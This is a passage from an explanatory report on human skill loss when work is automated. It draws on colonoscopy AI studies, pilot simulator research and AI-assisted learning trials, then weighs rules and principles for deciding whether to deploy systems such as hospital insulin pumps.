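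The hospital can therefore separate the two jobs. It might let the program answer routine questions without review and send pharmacists only the kinds of question where a trial has shown that they improve the answers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects single outputs in real time from those who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed or retrained. A safety officer could do the second job without working especially fast. If complaints about one drug double in a week, the officer may notice a fault that no single answer reveals.

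Nurses have less time to take over from the infusion pump, so the hospital should measure how long they need before deciding whether to use it. It could make a pump fail on a simulated patient at three in the morning, with normal staffing and no warning, and repeat this with different nurses until it knows roughly how long the slower ones take. If a real patient could be seriously harmed in less time than that, the pump needs a safe automatic response, such as switching to a low fixed dose and alerting staff. If the maker cannot provide a safe enough response, the hospital should keep giving insulin by hand.

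## Will people lose skills they need?

When a hospital installs automatic insulin pumps, its nurses can probably all work out a dose by hand. Two years later, some of them may no longer be able to, because the pumps have been calculating doses every day. The hospital would then fail the question about human control that it passed at launch, even though the pumps had not changed.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

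Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains that each decision to leave a task to the machine may be reasonable, but together these decisions take away the practice that maintained the skill. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Trainees can also pick up wrong habits by accepting a machine's errors as correct. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, which reports on a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, calls such trainees "mis-skilled".

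A nurse with 20 years' experience who can no longer calculate an insulin dose is deskilled. A colleague who qualified after pumps began calculating doses may never have learned how. A third nurse may have watched a badly set pump for months and now think its doses are normal.

*AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest of these problems to fix, at least in principle, because the hospital can bring back the practice that the machine replaced. It is also the easiest to notice, because a nurse's current results can be compared with earlier ones. A nurse who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare, and one who learned a wrong habit may feel confident about it.

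A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything. Suppose 100 nurses in a hospital group can calculate doses by hand. Six of them leave each year, and their replacements have only used pumps. After ten years only 40 of the 100 nurses can calculate doses by hand, though yearly tests of the original nurses would have shown perfect scores. If one nurse forgets, a colleague can help or teach her. Once the last of the 40 retires, the group will have to find a teacher elsewhere, and there may not be one if every hospital bought the same pumps.

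### Cooley, Rosenbrock and the two ways to automate

Engineers worried about skill loss long before today's AI. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) traced it to the "scientific management" of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who wanted managers to do the thinking and workers to follow exact instructions. Cooley argued that this approach had already broken up skilled manual work and that computers were now extending it to the work of designers and architects.

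One of Cooley's examples is the lathe. A skilled machinist knows how to move a cutting tool to shape a piece of metal. On a numerically controlled machine, somebody describes those movements in a programming language, so the machinist's knowledge goes into the program and the machinist has little left to do. Cooley described an alternative in which the machinist turns a crank or moves a joystick while watching a picture of the workpiece, and the computer converts those movements into the program. Both machines cut metal automatically, but only the second requires the machinist to keep using that skill.

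Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, saw the same choice in design work. *Engineers and the work that people do* (Rosenbrock, 1981) starts with a noisy, drab factory that made 800 light bulbs an hour. According to Cooley, Rosenbrock thought engineers could either give skilled designers better tools or break the designers' knowledge into a sequence of simple choices that someone with less training could make. Rosenbrock built a tool for skilled designers that displayed how stable a design was and how quickly it would respond. The displays suggested improvements, but the designer still had to judge them.

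Cooley offers little evidence of actual skill loss. Architects at a local authority reported that colleagues who had spent two or three years assembling building designs from parts stored in a computer struggled to find ordinary design jobs, because employers regarded them as deskilled. Nobody had tested whether these colleagues had lost skills. Cooley called for research into whether the technology or the way firms used it caused the loss.

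Design can still help a buyer choose between two products with the same accuracy. For example, one program for pharmacists might write the whole answer and ask the pharmacist to approve it with a click, while another might find the relevant passages in the reference books and leave the pharmacist to answer.

### Which skills are essential?

No organisation can preserve every skill that a machine makes unnecessary, and few would want to. A skill is essential if people need it to check the system, to work when the system is down or to train their successors, or if they value it for its own sake.

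| Skill | To check the system | To work without it | To train successors | Valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Yes, for rough estimates | Rarely, since every phone has a calculator | Yes, for teaching children about numbers | By some |
| Map reading | Yes, to notice an absurd route | Yes in the mountains, seldom in a city | Yes, where others will need it | By many walkers |
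| Manual flying | Yes | Yes | Yes | By many pilots |
| Reading scans | Yes, if doctors answer for the result | Yes, unless patients can wait | Yes, since easy scans prepare trainees for hard ones | By many radiologists |

The test works better on parts of a skill than on the whole. A nurse has to notice that a dose of 40 units is ten times too high, but doesn't need long division. Schools made a similar distinction when calculators arrived. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin children's mathematics. The fears proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and shifted emphasis to higher-order reasoning.

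Whether people need a skill also depends on their job. A mountain rescue team needs to be able to read a map in case its batteries die, but a taxi driver in a city can manage without that skill.

The condition about successors is easy to overlook because it can make a dull task essential. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Those are large benefits, but the reduced workload also means 44% less reading practice. A hospital that gives the easy scans to a program should ask how its next radiologists will learn.

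Engineers can't decide whether people value a skill for itself, so the team has to ask those who do the work. This condition justifies weaker precautions than the others. For example, a pharmacist who loves mixing ointments by hand has a reason to want time for it, but no patient will be harmed if the hospital refuses.

### Doctors who used AI to look for polyps

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

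*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

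Patients differed between the two periods. The later ones were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. They could not adjust for everything, and the records of more than a third of patients did not give the reason for the examination.

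*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other published objections. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous growths) per examination hardly changed. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall across several centres and most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour, and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. That pattern can arise by chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones.

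If the fall was real, a change in attention is a more plausible explanation than forgetting, because a doctor with 27 years' experience does not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. A letter by Levartovsky and Kopylov about the Polish results cites an eye-tracking study in which, when AI was on, doctors' eyes travelled less far over the image and they more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. People who have learned to wait for a marker will do worse when the AI is off. This would be closer to a bad habit than a lost skill, and might be quicker to correct.

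A Norwegian trial supports that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
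|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse after the software was removed than at the start. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, both results could be right, but a hospital that keeps using its software would see the effect found in Poland.

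The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it seems. For the experienced doctors, it is statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Some studies suggest that working with AI can improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study looked back at only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, and those who were already good at it improved faster. Doctors also improve with experience, so the software may not have caused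 these gains.

Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs testing, and Budzyń and two co-authors have called their own work hypothesis-generating. A hospital should measure the risk but not quote six percentage points as the expected loss.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours.

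Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer.) They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart.

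The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Nearly all the pilots noticed each time that something was odd, but many then failed to cross-check the other instruments or work out the cause.

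Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and Casner and colleagues suggest that following along with the automation may help pilots keep their thinking skills. But better navigators could also let their minds wander less because they find the task more absorbing. The experiment shows which skills were weak but only suggests that automation weakened them, because it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers.

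In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a manual landing approach and found that even fine control suffers without recent practice. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

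This finding seems to conflict with that of Casner and colleagues because the two studies measured performance differently. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude, and a pilot can become less precise while staying within such limits. The choice of measure also matters in a hospital, where a nurse who takes twice as long to calculate a dose but still gets it right would pass a written test but could fail in an emergency.

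### People who learn with an AI assistant

Experiments on learning are easier to run than experiments on forgetting, because a beginner can learn something measurable in an hour. Several randomised trials have found that people who get answers from an AI system do worse when they no longer have access to it.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some pupils used a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version that gave hints, and a control group used neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than the control group. Pupils who had used the hinting version largely avoided this loss, but their gain in practice did not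 lead to a comparable gain in skill. A manager who looked only at output would therefore have misjudged both versions.

Adults who program for a living show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% and the rest averaged 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. That is the skill people need most for checking AI-written code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

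How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

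*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others, and skipped more of them. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. A second trial with a fair entry test found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, which is probably the better estimate.

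In that second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, about the same as the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles: when asking the AI cost less, people asked more, and those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away. In both studies, people who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

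These sessions lasted from 15 minutes to about an hour, except in the Turkish schools, and the tests came soon afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. However, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed a lasting drop in performance. Longer-term evidence comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an observational study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but the study did not find this pattern among users on the rosters of elite competitions, where contestants must work without AI. Knowing that a test without AI is coming may encourage people to learn from the machine instead of relying on it. The elite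 competitors may also have been people who would have learned well anyway.

The gap in the evidence is even larger for medicine. Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that there is no direct causal evidence yet of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

### Keeping a skill in use

The simplest countermeasure is to do some of the work without the AI. In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling periods with the AI off and separately recording how well staff perform with and without it. The pilots' results support regular practice, since recent flying mattered more than years of experience. But the Polish doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without the software after it arrived. If their skill really fell, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent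 the decline.

People also need to practise without any help from the system. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the simulator study said they sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the display still shows the pilot what to do. A nurse who types in a dose suggested by the pump gets the same sort of practice.

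Having people answer before the machine does is one remedy for automation bias, and it also gives them practice. Noessel, in *Over-reliance and deskilling*, a talk for designers, calls this "human goes first". Software then compares the two answers and shows the person what they missed. This gives them immediate feedback on every case, which the Polish doctors did not get on their days without AI. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect and comes from the learning experiments, in which people who kept thinking for themselves lost less. It takes longer, because the person does the whole task and then reviews the comparison, and a hospital that bought a program to save work may not accept that.

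Regular drills suit failures that are too rare for daily practice, but repeating the same drill can leave people unprepared for other failures. In the simulator study, pilots whose airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots when instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. If a hospital always rehearses a dead pump battery, its nurses may not be ready for other pump faults. The hospital should vary the fault and sometimes leave the alarm silent.

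The countermeasure with the strongest experimental support is a change in the product's design. The hinting tutor and the ordinary chatbot used the same model, and the tutor's design accounted for most of the difference between the two groups of pupils. This randomised trial supports Rosenbrock's choice, but it studied pupils who were learning, not professionals trying to keep a skill.

### How many cases should people do unaided?

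Handling some cases without the AI gives people practice and lets the team measure whether its skills are declining. Nobody knows how many of these cases a doctor needs for practice, but a team can calculate how many it needs to measure skill.

Suppose a clinic does 4,000 colonoscopies a year and its doctors find adenomas in 28% of them without AI. The clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing if that rate falls to 22%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. For those two percentages the standard formula uses the number 7.84:

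*n* = 7.84 × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ (0.28 − 0.22)² ≈ 813

The clinic therefore needs about 813 unaided examinations before it introduces the software and another 813 afterwards. If it wants a result every year, it must do about one examination in five without the software. To detect a fall half as large, from 28% to 25%, it would need about 3,400 unaided examinations in each period, which is most of the examinations it does in a year.

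With eight doctors, 813 examinations come to about 100 each, or two a week. That is enough to judge the team but not any one doctor. In 100 examinations, chance alone can move a doctor's rate by about 9 percentage points in either direction, so a doctor could get considerably worse without anyone being able to prove it.

Doctors can also miss more when they work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the clinic's software did as well, about 66 of the 813 patients would go home with an adenoma that a doctor with AI would have found. For scans, the hospital can avoid this by having the radiologist read each one before seeing the program's result. A colonoscopy is harder to repeat, though software might be able to check the recording while the patient is still in the room.

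Measuring skill takes far fewer observations when staff can sit a direct test. Most patients' bowels contain no adenoma, so each examination gives little evidence of the doctor's skill. A nurse can do 20 made-up insulin calculations in half an hour, each with a right answer, without involving a patient.

### Is skill loss a reason not to deploy?

The argument for refusing a system because of skill loss starts from Bainbridge's point that the people who must take over from a machine lose the skill to do so. The loss may also be hard to reverse. A hospital can switch off a pump in a second, but retraining nurses may take years if the people who could teach them have left. An organisation that is unsure whether to deploy a system should therefore hesitate more than it would over a mistake it could undo.

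One counterargument is that societies have given up many skills, such as shoeing horses and using slide rules, and are better off. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the record of earlier technologies weighs against the fear of skill loss, and that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they might be less capable alone. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer have to search every frame for polyps may pay more attention to whether they have seen the whole bowel and what to do about what they find. They consider this unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or wrong.

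The colonoscopy figures can be used to weigh the two arguments against each other. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole gain if the software is on in more than about 43% of examinations, because 0.43 × 8.1 roughly equals 0.57 × 6. In the Polish centres it was on in 53%, so the net gain would have been about one and a half points. If the software were on nearly all the time, the gain would be much larger, and the remaining danger would be mostly on the few days when it failed.

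Both inputs are doubtful. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the control groups of the randomised trials may have become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. Many observational studies have found no benefit, and in a clinic where that is true, nothing offsets a loss of skill.

The reply is strongest for machines like the calculator, which is almost never wrong and is easy to replace. Few AI systems are as reliable or as replaceable. A hospital's program may depend on one supplier and one network connection, and it makes errors that only a skilled person would recognise. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* adds that calculators took over a narrow task, while AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, the skills that schools had pupils focus on instead when calculators arrived.

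Skill loss alone is therefore a good reason to refuse a system when the skill is essential for checking or for emergencies, a failure would do serious harm, and the organisation cannot or will not pay for enough practice. The insulin pump may well meet the first two conditions, so the decision depends on whether the hospital will fund the drills. If it will, it can deploy the pump on condition that the drills take place. If a skill is not essential for either purpose, losing it is not a reason to refuse a system.

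### Why nobody can know beforehand

A team can estimate errors before launch and time a takeover in a simulator, but a three-month pilot cannot show how much skill people will lose over two years. Never-skilling takes even longer to appear, and a hospital may not discover it until the first nurses who trained with the pumps are in charge of a ward at night.

Ordinary monitoring won't reveal the problem sooner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in the data. Records of AI use cover enormous numbers of workers but show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but not on the scale at which organisations deploy AI. A hospital's own figures don't show skill loss either, because while the pumps are running, doses are correct and patients do well whether or not the nurses could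 still manage without them.

By the time a loss of skill shows, it is hard to explain. The staff, the patients and the software will all have changed, and if every hospital in the region has bought pumps, there will be no comparison group. A long study may give a firm answer, but the supplier may have replaced the product by then.

The hospital should measure how well its nurses calculate doses before the pumps arrive, because it cannot get that baseline later. It should test speed as well as accuracy, include recently qualified nurses as a separate group, and repeat the test every six months. It should also decide in advance at what score it would return some of the calculations to the nurses, and who has the authority to order that even when the ward is busy and the pumps are working perfectly.

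## How the four answers combine into one decision

A hospital that asks all four questions about an insulin pump may get three reassuring answers and one bad one, so it needs a rule for turning the answers into a decision. It should choose the rule before it has the answers. Otherwise, a manager who strongly favours or opposes the pump can pick whichever rule gives the result they want.

### Three rules and three verdicts

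Under a veto rule, any bad answer stops the project. Under a weighing rule, the hospital adds up the expected harms and benefits and goes ahead if patients do better overall than they do now. Under a safeguard rule, the hospital goes ahead only with a specific remedy in place for each bad answer.

Suppose nurses calculate insulin doses by hand, and dosing errors seriously harm 12 patients a year. The pump would reduce that number to 5. It responds to faults safely and automatically, and nurses can take over in time. But the hospital expects most nurses to lose the ability to calculate doses within two years, and guesses that, as a result, pump failures would seriously harm 2 more patients a year. Regular drills would prevent this loss of skill and take 600 hours of nursing time a year.

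| Rule | Verdict | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Decline, because nurses would lose an essential skill | 12 |
| Weighing | Deploy, with or without drills | 7 without drills |
| Safeguard | Deploy if the hospital funds the drills, otherwise decline | 5 with drills, 12 if it declines |

A veto is easy to apply and hard to get around by argument, but it treats a small weakness the same as a lethal one. In this case, it gives patients the worst result in the table.

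Weighing accounts for the benefits, but it relies on the guess of 2 extra harms, which nobody can check before launch. A good answer can also hide a bad one. Srivastava and Sah (2026) deal with a similar problem in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, where they score how automated a system is. They score who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect a failure, then use the highest score instead of the average. Scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 average to a moderate 0.53, but the 0.9 means that people are very slow to detect failures, and they can't override a failure they haven't noticed, however easy the override is.

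If the hospital refuses to pay for the drills, the safeguard rule keeps the pump out, even though 5 fewer patients would come to harm each year if the hospital deployed it without drills. The argument for the rule is that lost skill could harm many more than the estimated 2 patients a year, and that a hospital allowed to skip the drills will probably skip them.

Safeguards also protect patients only while staff maintain them. If a project depends on six safeguards and staff maintain each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six will be in place only 53% of the time. A safeguard can also cause problems elsewhere. For example, an extra alarm can distract nurses from others. The team should therefore ask the four questions again about the system with its safeguards included.

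A sensible policy uses all three rules. The hospital first looks for a safeguard for each bad answer. It declines to deploy the system if a failure could do serious harm and nobody can name a safeguard that works. Otherwise, it weighs the remaining risks against current practice.

### How one answer changes another

When a system encounters a situation its designers didn't foresee, the usual fallback is to hand the work to a person. That person needs real control, which requires skill. So "staff will take over" is a good answer to the question about unforeseen situations only if staff have both the control and the skill to do it, and will still have them in two years.

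Bainbridge warned that a reliable system leaves its supervisors less able to step in. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same problem, as does *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on how systems explain themselves to operators.

A better system can therefore do more harm. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year, and people do not recover from 10% of the failures in time. A new version fails only 50 times, but its operators are out of practice and do not recover from 40%:

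100 × 0.10 = 10 harms a year

50 × 0.40 = 20 harms a year

The example assumes that every unrecovered failure causes one equally serious harm, that recovered failures cause none, and that lack of practice explains the whole rise from 10% to 40%. The 40% is invented. The studies of pilots and endoscopists make some decline in skill plausible but don't measure it in a case like this.

The new version is safer if the unrecovered share stays below 20%, because at 20% its 50 failures would cause 10 harms, the same as the old version. If the share reaches 40%, the new version has to fail fewer than 25 times a year to be safer. In general, an improvement reduces harm when it cuts failures by a larger factor than it raises the unrecovered share. Drills that kept the share at 10% would reduce the new version's harms to 5.

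Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations can separately reduce the chance of a failure and the chance that a failure causes harm. Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after it installed faulty software. On their assumed figures, stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing would have cut it to $45 million. Multiplying the two improvements gives an expected loss of $7.5 million with both in place. This last figure holds only if staff who rarely see a failure stop the software as quickly as staff who see one every week.

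*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar effect on output. Workers in the model decide how much effort to make, and they make less when the AI system is better. Output still rises if the system is reliable and workers' skill never changes, but it can fall if skill depends on past effort or if the system sometimes fails. A worker who expects a good draft prepares less, and so has less to fall back on when the draft is useless. In some conditions, output falls even though the system's good drafts have improved and it fails no more often than before. The model covers productivity, not injuries, and it shows that such falls are possible but not that they are common.

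Another model, in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), implies that occasional AI failures strengthen human ability because they force people to practise. A hospital shouldn't leave faults in a pump to make staff practise, since drills provide practice without endangering patients.

### The case for a cliff edge

If partly automated systems weaken the people who supervise them, one response is to avoid partial automation. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, call this the "cliff-edge" principle. Under this principle, designers should keep a person in active control until a machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then switch to full automation in one step. The argument builds on design researcher Don Norman's 1990 suggestion that designers should either improve automation or remove it.

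Two more versions of the invented system show why the middle could be dangerous.

| Version | Failures a year | Share unrecovered | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Better | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Better still | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Runs without people | 5 | 100% | 5 |

A supplier that released each version as soon as it was ready would give its customers two versions worse than the original. A supplier following the cliff-edge principle would wait for the last version. Young and Stanton's standard is stricter, because they ask for perfect reliability, which rules out 5 failures a year.

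Young and Stanton don't want the technology to sit unused in the meantime. They prefer to start from a problem people have and help them with it. Over a quarter of road collisions are rear-end crashes, partly because drivers find it hard to judge how fast they are closing on the car in front. Adaptive cruise control deals with this by taking over speed control. Young and Stanton would instead use the same sensors to show drivers the gap or warn them about it, or look for a cheaper remedy such as better brake lights. They also accept automating small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or a faster response than people can manage, such as traction control, and they accept safety systems that stay in the background until needed.

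Crash data from the United States fit this distinction. MITRE, a non-profit that analyses safety data with carmakers and the government, reports nearly 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes among 2021–23 models with automatic emergency braking, which works in the background. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its clearest evidence came from older BMW and Nissan cars, so newer systems may do better. A lack of benefit also doesn't prove that partial automation makes driving more dangerous.

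Waymo's taxis are harder to fit into the principle. They have a better crash record than human drivers and no passenger has to be ready to take over, but they are not perfect, work only in certain areas and sometimes get help from remote staff. Young and Stanton expected cars to need a human fallback for several decades, and their principle, taken strictly, would have kept these taxis off the road. The evidence fits a looser version better, in which designers automate the whole task within limits where the system can cope alone and leave people in charge everywhere else.

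### The case for high automation with high control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so more automation need not mean less control. A phone camera scores high on both because it sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user can preview the picture and tap the screen to change the focus.

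One of his examples compares four ways to give pain relief after surgery.

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes |
| High automation | A machine chooses the dose from sensor data | The patient squeezes the trigger, and software sets a safe dose for that patient and explains any limit |

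Shneiderman prefers the last design, and adds a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of the devices. The design's advantage is that the patient knows how much it hurts, which no sensor can measure, and the software can work out how much medicine is safe. Someone supervising an automated car makes no such separate contribution, because they are watching the machine do a task they would otherwise do themselves. Young and Stanton might well accept the pain-relief device, since the patient takes an active part throughout.

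Shneiderman doesn't want every system to have high levels of both automation and human control. Airbags and pacemakers must act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano or ride a bicycle usually want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. Boeing left an automatic system on its 737 MAX out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed. Too much human control can also be deadly, so he favours devices such as an ignition lock that stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

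The two positions conflict most clearly over adding automation gradually. Shneiderman approves of carmakers that add lane control, parking help and automatic braking one at a time, because they can refine each feature as they go. Young and Stanton see some of those steps as dangerous intermediate levels of automation. They base their case on loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant, which Shneiderman admits remain hard problems.

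Shneiderman's framework is also difficult to test because, as he acknowledges, there is no agreed way to measure control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of such frameworks, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low control, while Shneiderman cites spell-checking as a task in which designers have preserved the user's control. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) interprets his goal as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. A buyer could test a system against that goal by measuring how well supervisors recover from failures.

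A good experiment would compare several degrees of automation, each with ordinary and with excellent controls. It would measure how trained staff perform after months of use, both when the system works and when it fails. If staff recovered less well from failures as automation increased, even with excellent controls, and total harm was highest at intermediate degrees of automation, the results would favour Young and Stanton. If staff with excellent controls still recovered well as automation increased, the results would favour Shneiderman.

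Existing studies answer only part of this. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that people did worse when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning found no such effect among professional operators in a simulated nuclear plant, and concluded that the idea is of little use to designers. Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because a plant valve failed while the automated assistant being tested kept working. The study also had only eight crews in each condition. Both sides agree that there is little research on trained staff in realistic settings, and Wickens and colleagues regard the question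 as open.

The evidence about drivers is also disputed. In a 2023 review for the *Ergonomics* special issue *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, Chu and Liu argue that short laboratory experiments cannot establish whether drivers become complacent over the long term. A buyer who must decide before researchers settle this can ask the supplier how often trained users recovered from failures after several months with the product. If the supplier doesn't know, the buyer should be more suspicious of a partly automated system than of either a simple aid or a system that needs no supervision.

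### The harm of not deploying

The four questions do not cover who would be harmed if the organisation did not deploy the system. This needs to be a fifth question, because an organisation that checks only for dangers in the new system will favour the old way of working even when it is worse.

Banning an AI system until it is perfect can cause a lot of harm. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study by IIHS, which covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Over 50 million miles, that is 64 crashes instead of about 203. If human drivers had covered those miles instead, a ban on the taxis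 until they were perfect would have led to about 139 more crashes. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Young and Stanton accept that delay has a drawback. They cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves that even slightly safer automated cars could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but question whether such figures allow for the problems that automation causes for drivers.

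Harm from using a system is easier to notice than harm from declining one. If a new program misses a heart attack, the patient's family may sue the hospital, but if the hospital declines a program that would have spotted the heart attack, nobody will know which patient it would have saved. Managers who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to ask for too much proof.

A simple calculation can show when proof is worth waiting for. Suppose a program will prevent 12 serious harms a year if it works and cause 30 if it doesn't. A three-month trial will show whether it works, but patients get no benefit while the trial runs. The table gives the expected change in harms over the first year.

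| Chance that the program works | Deploy now | Trial first | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 more | 6.3 fewer | No change |
| 95% | 9.9 fewer | 8.6 fewer | No change |

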